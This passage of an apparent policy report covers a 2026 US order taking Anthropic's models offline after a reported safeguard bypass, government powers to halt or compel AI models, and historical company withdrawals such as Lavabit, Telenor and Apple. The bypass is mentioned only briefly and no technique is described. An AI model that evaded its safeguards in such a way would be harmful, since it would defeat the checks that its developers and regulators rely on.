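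The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks export law plausibly covers model weights, but doubts that it covers use of a model over the internet, because the weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Anthropic concentrated on negotiating. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably win if it sued, but would lose most of its chance of a political settlement.

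### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company first tried to show it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found Anthropic's changes inadequate and asked for more. That suggests the concern was not purely political, although the account comes from the government.

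In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The letter also let those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, use the model. Anthropic could now sort customers by organisation, which was far easier than sorting people by nationality. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

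By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing cooperation. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so the promises were probably among the conditions for restoring access. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, the government gained more from these promises than from the new classifier.

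### Obeying an order to stop

In June Anthropic had to decide whether the order was lawful, whether to challenge it, and how to comply. It could comply without concluding that Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell, and it could tell angry customers that the law required it to comply.

A company that shuts down rather than comply with a demand has no government order to justify cutting off its customers. It must judge for itself that complying would do enough harm to justify doing so, and it must expect the government to resist. In June, officials wanted the models offline, so Anthropic's engineers needed only a few hours to cut off access. Officials who wanted a model to keep running might go to court or use copies they already had. Anthropic's quick compliance is therefore poor evidence that a company could shut down in protest, even though it is good evidence of what its engineers can do.

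### OpenAI's delay

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said officials were worried because the model's abilities were similar to Mythos's.

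OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company gave officials the names of customers and received their feedback. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July.

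A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. Trump's executive order does rule out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's models offline by other means. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary process. That sounds much like a threat to penalize companies that refuse a request. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it had been discussing the launch with officials since before the order to Anthropic. The delay was also less disruptive than a recall, because the public had not yet started using the model.

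### Powers to order a model off the market

The European Union has a more explicit power. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market under Article 93 of the AI Act. Because this power applies to a territory, a developer could probably comply by blocking access from inside the EU, which is much easier than checking every user's nationality.

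Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified when a stopped system may restart. Anthropic and the US government took more than two weeks to negotiate when access could resume.

California may create its own power to halt AI models. In September Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group on strengthening the state's AI safety laws and asked whether developers should be required to be able to shut down their models. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal Anthropic sent in reply on 15 October. Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic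 harm. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI's recommendations, sent five days later, supported shutdown controls but not these court orders.

Anthropic's proposal would require officials to persuade a judge before they could stop a model. The Fable 5 bypass, at least as Anthropic described it, would probably not have met the standard.

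## What happened when earlier technology companies closed or withdrew?

Neither the Pentagon dispute nor the June order led an AI company to close or leave a country. The closest evidence comes from companies that ran email, search, phone networks and online storage. Four of them stopped offering a service or feature after a government made demands they disliked. The messaging service Signal has repeatedly threatened to do the same.

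### Lavabit closes its email service

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, a Texas email provider with more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013 federal investigators obtained a court order to record one account's metadata in real time (who wrote to whom and when, but not what they wrote). The account belonged to Edward Snowden, who had leaked National Security Agency documents shortly before the order. The court kept his name secret, but a redaction error confirmed it in 2016. Levison had answered at least two dozen earlier subpoenas and did not object to all surveillance.

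Lavabit protected all its users' traffic with just five pairs of encryption keys, as Judge Agee explained in the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *In Re* (2014). Investigators needed the private keys to pick out one person's metadata, and anyone with those keys could also read every other user's traffic. The order did not permit investigators to do that, but users would have had to trust them to obey it.

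Levison stalled. On 13 July he offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000, but planned to deliver it after 60 days or whenever his schedule allowed. The government wanted it immediately and had no way to check what he sent. He then let investigators install their recording device, which was useless without the keys. On 1 August the district court ordered him to hand over the keys by the next afternoon, and he gave the FBI an 11-page printout in largely illegible 4-point type. On 5 August the court fined him $5,000 a day for contempt. Levison supplied usable keys two days later and shut Lavabit down on 8 August, writing on its website that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people".

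The government therefore already had the keys when Lavabit closed. The closure still made the keys much less useful, because no new mail passed through the servers. Agee noted that a private key can sometimes also decrypt past traffic, so closing could not protect anything investigators had already recorded. Investigators lost six weeks of data on their target because of Levison's earlier delays, not the closure.

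Lavabit's users lost their email without warning, and almost none of them had any connection to the investigation. In October Levison gave them until the 18th to change their passwords, after which they could download their old messages. He also lost a business he had spent nearly ten years building. Silent Circle, another provider, closed its encrypted email service soon after Lavabit and erased its keys before any government had asked for them, which protected its users' secrets better than Lavabit's closure did.

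Levison appealed and lost in April 2014. The judges upheld the contempt finding because he had not raised his main legal arguments in the lower court, where he had represented himself for part of the case. They did not decide whether the government can compel a company to surrender its master keys, as Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out. Levison had therefore given up his business without obtaining a ruling that might have protected other companies.

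He relaunched Lavabit in January 2017 with a new design whose highest security setting prevented the company from reading users' mail, even under a court order. The service still exists, but in November 2026 it was not accepting new users.

### Google stops censoring search in China

Google opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, in January 2006. As a condition of operating there, it removed results that the authorities prohibited, and it told users when it did. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that Google would stop removing those results, although the government had made no new demand. He said that hackers in China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists.

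After two months of talks, Google began redirecting google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Chinese authorities objected, and that summer Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page containing a link. China then renewed Google's licence. Google had withdrawn one product but stayed in the Chinese market, where it kept engineers and advertising staff.

Google's withdrawal did not give people in China a freer internet. When someone on the mainland searched for a sensitive term on Google's Hong Kong site, the state's filters blocked the results or cut the connection. In 2012 Google began warning users which terms were likely to cause this, but it dropped the warnings within months. In 2014 the authorities blocked almost all of Google's services.

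The research firm Analysys International estimated that Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about 36 per cent at the end of 2009 to just under 20 per cent a year later, while the share of Baidu, its main Chinese competitor, rose from 58 to about 75 per cent. Baidu censored its results, so the government lost nothing it needed. Google gave up a small part of its revenue at the time and a much larger opportunity later. In return, its own staff no longer did the censoring, which matters if the objection is to taking part in censorship.

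Google's leaders did not stick to their decision. In August 2018 The Intercept, a news site, reported that the company had been secretly building a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, since 2017. More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter, months after a staff revolt led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly. Without the leak, Google might well have returned to China on terms similar to those it rejected in 2010.

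### Telenor sells its network in Myanmar

Telenor, a phone company in which the Norwegian state owns 54 per cent, had more than 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The new military government repeatedly asked Telenor for the call logs, locations and personal details of people it suspected of opposing the coup. It also wanted the company to install equipment for intercepting communications. In September 2021, Telenor said it had refused to install the equipment, but it handed over customer records throughout.

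In July 2021 Telenor announced it would sell its whole Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm, for $105 million, according to Light Reading's *Telenor bids final farewell to Myanmar*. Telenor's chief executive, Sigve Brekke, said the company had to leave to "adhere to our own values on human rights" and because Myanmar's laws conflicted with European ones, as quoted in Reuters' *Telenor says sale of Myanmar unit gets final approval from junta* (2022).

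The sale needed the junta's approval, which did not come until March 2022. A key condition was that M1 take a local partner. This was Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with strong ties to the military, which was to own 80 per cent of the joint venture, according to Myanmar Now's *Military-linked conglomerate set to own 80% of Telenor Myanmar*. M1 transferred control to Shwe Byain Phyu on 12 May, according to Mizzima, a Myanmar news outlet.

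Telenor had said the handover would include all of its Myanmar unit's assets, including call records, according to Reuters' *Myanmar junta backs Telenor unit sale*. Norwegian police say the sale also included "sanctioned surveillance equipment". Before the sale, the military had to ask Telenor for one customer's records at a time. Afterwards, a company close to the military held the records of 18 million people. Telenor's staff no longer had to carry out the junta's orders, but its customers were probably in more danger.

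The best-documented harm followed data requests that the military made after Telenor had announced it would leave Myanmar but before it left. A lawsuit on behalf of Telenor's customers alleges that its Myanmar subsidiary shared data on at least 1,253 phone numbers, including that of Zeya Thaw, a rapper and opposition politician. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*, which gives the claimants' account, the military asked for his call logs on 31 October 2021. The subsidiary supplied them, even though its own assessment had found that doing so would probably lead to his arrest. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, and the junta executed him the following July. The military also requested data on another activist, Aung Thu, in September 2021 and rearrested him at the prison gate the next month, on the day he was due to be freed.

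Telenor says it had no real choice because employees who disobeyed "risked imprisonment, torture or the death penalty", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). This defence is serious because deleting the records or switching off the network would have exposed those employees to the same punishments. A shutdown would also have cut off millions of people during a violent crackdown.

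Telenor could have prepared better, however. The Norwegian National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, investigated after the research group SOMO filed a complaint on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society groups. According to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*, the Contact Point found in December 2025 that Telenor had never assessed the possibility of full military rule or planned how it would leave responsibly if that happened. It also found that Telenor took almost no steps to reduce the danger to customers, such as helping them protect their communications. Telenor (2025) disputes several of the conclusions and says that it acted under pressure from both the junta and international sanctions.

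Telenor still faces legal action over its exit from Myanmar. Norwegian police raided its headquarters on 15 September 2026 on suspicion that it had aided crimes against humanity and broken sanctions. Telenor confirmed that it faced two charges, according to Telecompaper's *Telenor charged in Norwegian investigation into alleged crimes against humanity in Myanmar*. In Norwegian law, a charge is a formal step in an investigation that comes before any indictment. Two days after the raid, a district court let the customers' class action proceed. The customers want about €9,000 each, or at least 130 million kroner in total, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor appealed in October against the decision to hear the claims together.

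### Apple withdraws an encryption feature in Britain

Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. When a customer turns it on, the encryption keys to most of their data stay on their devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant. Without ADP, Apple holds the keys to backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data.

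In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Its exact terms remain secret. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is also challenging such orders, cites reports that the notice covered Apple's users worldwide. Computer Weekly reported that it extended to everything users store on iCloud, relying on a court document based on "assumed facts", which let the judges consider the law without the government confirming those facts.

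Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain that February. It cannot turn the feature off remotely for people who already have it, so it said it would give them time to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. By November 2026 it had still not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple says it has never built "a backdoor or master key" to any product and never will. Its messaging and video-call services remain fully encrypted in Britain.

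Unlike the other companies, Apple withdrew the protection but kept selling the product. For British customers without ADP, Apple holds the keys and can answer a warrant, which is much of what the government wanted. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied". A government spokesperson told him that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators.

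Apple's customers elsewhere kept ADP, though Apple's decision was probably not the only reason. American officials pressed Britain to back down, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The new order reportedly covered only British users, so withdrawing ADP in Britain would have come much closer to satisfying it than to satisfying the original.

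British customers who wanted the strongest protection lost the most. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains that Advanced Data Protection makes it impossible to detect illegal material on Apple's servers, so police and child protection investigators probably gained something from its withdrawal. Apple gave up an optional feature in one country and lost no obvious source of revenue.

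The courts have not yet decided whether the order is lawful. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025 because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that saying so would damage national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found officials had authorised newspaper briefings about the order they refused to confirm. The judges expect to consider the order's lawfulness in the first half of 2027, including whether the government can use this power to control how much security a company offers.

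### Signal threatens to leave

Signal, a non-profit messaging service, encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. In February 2023 its president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC that Signal "would absolutely, 100% walk" from Britain if a proposed online safety law forced it to weaken that encryption. The bill would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, require services to scan private messages for child abuse material. That September a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would require scanning only where technically feasible. Parliament kept the power in the law, and Signal stayed in Britain.

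Whittaker made a similar threat in October 2025 over a European Union proposal to make scanning compulsory. Germany declined to support the proposal, and the following month EU governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. In both cases larger companies, security researchers and many politicians also objected, so it is hard to say how much the threats achieved.

Signal's threats to leave were at least believable, because it does not depend on profits from any one country and could hardly scan messages without giving up the privacy people use it for. Some governments also rely on it. When Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, threatened in early 2025 to leave Sweden over a proposed law, the Swedish armed forces also opposed the proposal, having recently told staff to use Signal for unclassified conversations. But a threat to leave has no force against a government that would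 be glad to see the service go, such as Russia's, which blocked Signal in August 2024.

### What made withdrawal work

| Case | What the government could still use afterwards | Who else could give it what it wanted | Did the company prevent the harm it feared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavabit | Keys it already had, but no new mail | Nobody | Largely, by ending the service |
| Google in China | Its own internet filters | Baidu | No, but Google stopped taking part |
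| Telenor in Myanmar | The network and its records, through a military-linked owner | The buyer | No, and the sale probably made it worse |
| Apple in Britain | iCloud data without ADP, with a warrant | Nobody | Abroad so far, but not for most British users |
| Signal | Almost no user data | Nobody, for Signal's messages | Yes so far, without leaving |

The effect of closing seems to depend mostly on what the company leaves behind. Lavabit's keys were valuable only while people kept sending mail through its servers, but Telenor's network and records were just as useful to a new owner. A frontier model is more like Telenor's network, because its weights would remain usable after the company closed.

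Signal and Apple limited what a government could take by designing their products so that the companies themselves could not read the data. AI developers can copy this only in part. They can keep fewer customer records and store the model weights in fewer places, but they cannot run a model without storing its weights somewhere.

The cases also differ in how easily the government could turn to someone else. Only Lavabit could provide the metadata from Snowden's account, but Baidu was already providing censored search, and the Pentagon could use OpenAI. A developer with a model far better than any competitor's would be harder to replace, at least until the others caught up.

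Lavabit's small size made closing easier but not more effective. Levison had no board to persuade, and his users could find another email provider. The same decision would be much slower and more painful for a frontier developer. But a large customer base may also make a threat to withdraw more persuasive, as long as the government wants those customers to keep their service.

An AI developer may be able to withdraw faster than Telenor did. Telenor needed the junta's approval to complete its sale, and it kept handing over records for months while it waited. Anthropic took its two models offline within hours in June. But a developer that tried to escape a demand by selling its business would face Telenor's problem, because officials might be able to delay the sale or influence who bought it.

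Public attention helped only when it reached someone with power over the government making the demand. Google's announcement made news worldwide but did not loosen Chinese censorship. The leak of Apple's order brought in the US government, which Britain could not easily ignore. An American developer in a dispute with the US government is unlikely to find an equally powerful foreign ally, and would have to rely on courts, Congress and voters. Lavabit was the only one of these five companies resisting its own government, and the only one that closed.

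These cases are a biased sample. People remember Lavabit because Levison closed it dramatically and the court later unsealed its records. Companies that comply usually do so quietly. Yahoo fought a secret US surveillance order in 2007 and 2008, lost, and complied under threat of a $250,000 daily fine that the public did not learn about until 2014. Telenor's departure drew protests at the time, but the public did not learn how often it had given the junta customer data until August 2025, when the Norwegian broadcaster NRK revealed that it had done so hundreds of times. Successful resistance can be just as hard to see, since a government that drops a demand after a private objection has little reason to announce it.

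## Can a government prevent an AI company from stopping?

US law generally lets owners shut a business, even one the government finds useful. No American official made Ladar Levison reopen Lavabit after he closed it, for example. But officials can delay a closure, punish the people responsible and keep using what the company leaves behind. Most of these powers have not been tested against an AI developer.

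### The right to close a business

The leading case is *Textile Workers v. Darlington* (1965), which concerned a textile mill in South Carolina. In September 1956, workers at Darlington Manufacturing voted narrowly for a union. Six days later the board voted to liquidate the company, and in December it auctioned off the machinery. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, as far as federal labour law is concerned, "an employer has the absolute right to terminate his entire business", even out of spite.

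Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that an owner who closes everything gains no future advantage over the workers, and he compared closure to all the employees quitting at once. He called a ban on going out of business a "startling innovation" that courts should not read into a statute unless Congress clearly intended it.

The ruling interprets one labour statute and does not create a constitutional right to close. It covers only a genuine and complete closure. Darlington's president, Roger Milliken, and his family also controlled 16 other textile manufacturers. The Court held that closing part of a business is illegal if the owners mean to discourage unions in the remaining parts and could foresee that effect. The case went back to the labour board, and the Milliken group eventually paid $5 million to settle it in 1980. Judges would probably be just as suspicious of an AI company that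 closed one subsidiary and moved its staff and model to another.

Closing doesn't cancel a company's debts or contracts. A large employer must normally give 60 days' notice of a shutdown or pay workers for any days of notice they didn't get. These rules make closing more expensive, but they don't forbid it.

Utilities and carriers have less freedom. A railway needs a federal board's permission to abandon a line, and a telephone carrier needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission to end service to a community. But in *Brooks-Scanlon* (1920) the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not force a lumber company to keep running an unprofitable railway. AI developers have no comparable duty to serve the public. Congress could create one if hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on a few models.

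### What the Defense Production Act allows

To obtain a product from an unwilling American company, officials would probably start with the Defense Production Act (DPA), which they threatened to use against Anthropic in February. Title I contains the act's main powers of compulsion. It lets an agency acting for the president place an order with a priority rating, which the supplier must normally accept and fill before its unrated work. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that for AI, this would give the government priority access to the same product everyone else buys. Agencies regularly use rated orders for defence purchases, including software, so a developer may already have a rated contract.

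The president can also make a company accept a contract it does not want, if he finds the company capable of doing the work. And he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian buyers. The Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But officials have rarely used allocation since the Korean War, as James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented. Courts have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

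According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controls on a material's general distribution in the market, so the president might not need to make them before issuing an order to a single AI company.

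Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. A frontier developer could easily pay that fine, but its executives would worry about prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defies the judge risks fines for contempt, as Lavabit did. The Act protects a company from claims for damages if obeying an order makes it break other contracts.

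A stopgap funding bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law on 2 September. Unless Congress acts again, the president will be unable to issue new Title I orders after 11 December. The Act's powers lapsed in October and November 2025 until Congress revived them, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

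A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the president use the priority power only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August. The limit might not restrain a determined president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

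### Dropping contract terms or retraining the model

Rozenshtein distinguishes an order to supply Claude without contractual usage restrictions from an order to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safety restrictions.

If officials wanted only the contract terms removed, they could argue that the product would stay the same because the model's weights and abilities would not change. They could also cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government would be demanding a new product. The regulations also let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

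Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI and observed that neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The contract's history also helps the government, because Anthropic had already given the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, so it would struggle to show that its terms were a fixed part of the product.

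An order to retrain the model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have claimed that the DPA can force a company to make things it does not normally make. Baker replies that if Congress meant to grant that power, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of officials who find vast powers in vague statutes, and it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining.

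Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. Another in California did order it, but the FBI got into that phone another way before a higher court could rule. The DPA expressly allows compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI developer than it had against Apple.

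Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. If a developer's training decisions are like an editor's, an order to remove a model's objections to mass surveillance might be unconstitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

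The government could answer the free-speech argument with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools that objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people argued that hosting its recruiters would make them endorse it. The Court unanimously disagreed, because nobody would mistake hosting a recruiter for agreeing with him. Military analysts using Claude on a classified network would not mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions either. The argument is therefore probably strongest against forced retraining, which would require the company's engineers to build values they reject into the model, and weak against an order that changes only contract terms.

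### A product nobody can buy

Rozenshtein's analysis assumes that Anthropic is still selling Claude. No court appears to have decided whether a rated order would bind a developer that had withdrawn its model from every customer before the order arrived.

The text of the rules gives a developer that has stopped operating a good argument for rejecting a government order. Under the regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), a Commerce Department agency, a supplier may reject an order "for a service not performed", and a developer that serves nobody does not perform the service. The Commerce rule does not require the supplier to be unable to perform it, whereas the Transportation Department's version, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), lets a supplier reject an order only for a service "not capable of being performed". The Act itself lets the president require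 a company to accept an order in preference to other orders, a power that makes little sense if there are no other orders. And a judge who shared Harlan's view would want clear words from Congress before holding that a company must stay in business.

However, the Commerce Department can override the grounds for rejection. The Act applies to anyone the president finds "capable" of performing, and a developer that still has its weights, computers and staff is capable. The allocation power covers facilities as well as products, so officials might try to direct how the developer's data centres are used. A judge might also think that a company that withdrew its model the day after a threat did so to evade the law.

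A developer that stopped selling its model but kept running it for safety research would have a weaker legal argument for refusing government orders than one that closed completely. A supplier can reject rated orders for something it provides only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. Otherwise, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in that period, whichever is greater. A developer that had been selling half its model's output might therefore have to accept government orders for at least half, even if it had no other customers left.

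Whether a developer closes before or after the government issues an order probably matters most. A developer that closes before any order exists can say that there was no duty for it to breach. Closing after an order looks much more like wilful disobedience.

### Seizing the company

The DPA once allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The most important American case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided in 1952. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he needed authority from Congress to do so. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

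Two statutes at the time allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met them. One was the DPA provision that later expired. The other, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work. If a company refuses, the president can take over its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. Wilful refusal is also punishable by up to three years in prison. When the DPA lapsed during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied partly on this law to keep placing priority orders.

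The law fits factories better than AI companies, though the government would have a real, if novel, argument for applying it to them. A hosted model is arguably a service rather than an article, and a model sold to millions of civilians is hard to describe as something the government buys exclusively for the armed forces. A military version such as Claude Gov would fit better, but the "plant" might be a data centre owned by a cloud company that has not refused any demand.

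Congress could settle the matter with a new law. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 statute, and the government ran them until 1920. The Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes, so nationalising a frontier developer at its market value could cost more than a trillion dollars. Porcaro's idea of taking only Anthropic's two controlling shares might cost far less.

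### Whether a seized laboratory would work

A government that seized an AI company could not simply make its engineers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. Courts have long refused to order people to perform employment contracts, and the DPA's priority power expressly excludes those contracts. Most leading US developers are based in California, which voids most non-compete clauses, so their engineers could join a competitor.

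The constitutional ban on involuntary servitude protects people who quit better than people who organise a strike. In 1946, while the government was running coal mines it had seized, the miners' union stopped work in defiance of a court order. The Supreme Court upheld contempt findings against the union and its leader, John L. Lewis. AI executives who planned a mass resignation to defeat a court order might face similar charges. Congress could also conscript people, because the Supreme Court has held that a military draft is not involuntary servitude. But the United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, and drafting AI researchers would need a new law.

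If most of the staff left, the laboratory might soon struggle. Running a frontier model for many users takes large groups of specialised computers, software tuned to them, and people who can repair faults and respond to attacks. Training a better one also requires judgement about data, experiments and failures, much of which nobody has written down. Truman faced a milder version of this problem because he kept the steel companies' presidents as managers and relied on the existing workers, who were willing to work for the government.

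The government would not need the whole company to use an existing model. Cloud companies already host frontier models, and the Pentagon runs Claude on its own networks. A cloud company's engineers could probably keep a model working for months if they had the weights and the software that runs them. A competitor could supply engineers who know how to train the next model. Many of the original staff might also stay, because they need the salary, hold work visas tied to the job, agree with the government or fear that less careful people would replace them.

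Staff departures would therefore do much more to hinder a government that wanted new models than one that wanted to keep using the current model. The Pentagon's demand in February was mainly about uses of a model it already had.

### Deleting, selling or moving the weights

In ordinary times a developer can delete its own model, subject to its contracts and its directors' duties. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise is company policy, and it could be hard to keep if the company closed.

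Deleting a model's weights becomes riskier once a legal dispute is likely. Parties to a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and the weights could be evidence of what the model was trained on, what it could do or why it caused harm. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing the company wanted them. Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A company that deleted its weights in defiance of a court order would also risk contempt.

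It is less clear whether a DPA order alone would make deletion illegal. An order to supply a model implies that the supplier must keep it, so prosecutors could call deletion a wilful refusal to perform. They would have a much weaker case if the developer deleted the weights before any demand or investigation, as Silent Circle's founders did with their email keys in 2013.

Creditors' rights also limit a company's freedom to delete its model weights. A lender may have a claim on the weights as security for a loan, and an insolvent company cannot destroy or give away valuable property at its creditors' expense. Once a company files for bankruptcy, its managers or a court-appointed trustee must preserve what it owns for those creditors. A trustee might then sell the weights to the highest bidder, perhaps one that would accept the demand the founders had closed the company to avoid.

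Selling the weights to a foreign buyer or moving them abroad would involve other officials. A government committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, and the president can block them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule. Its June letter to Anthropic showed that it could restore control quickly. Even if the weights reached another country, that country's government could make its own demands. A developer could also publish the weights for anyone to download, but this would be a poor option for a company that had closed because it feared misuse.

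### Promising not to withdraw

A government can also secure continued access by contract before any dispute begins. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government for about $1.2 billion. Israeli officials said at the time that its terms would prevent the companies from shutting off services under pressure from a boycott. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported in October 2025 that the companies also could not restrict a government user for breaking their ordinary terms of service, and would face penalties if they did.

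Microsoft, which was freer to act, cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its services in September 2025, after an inquiry into reports that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Google or Amazon would have risked a breach-of-contract claim by doing the same under the reported Nimbus terms.

The US General Services Administration proposed contract terms in March 2026 that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for any lawful purpose. A supplier that disliked how an agency was using the model could then no longer withdraw permission. But if the model ran only on the supplier's servers, the government would still need the supplier to keep them running, so the licence would be much less useful than if the government had its own copy.

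The government has a similar advantage even without that licence. When a federal agency uses copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for compensation but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. Copyright may not protect model weights at all. If a developer cancelled the Pentagon's licence and the Pentagon went on using its copy, the developer could probably seek only compensation.

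Many federal contracts also require the supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending. The Pentagon can leave out this requirement in the more flexible agreements it often signs for new technology, so a developer would need to check its own contract. Bankruptcy would not necessarily free the developer either, because a customer licensed to use certain kinds of intellectual property can often keep that licence when the owner goes bankrupt, although it cannot make the bankrupt company provide updates or support.

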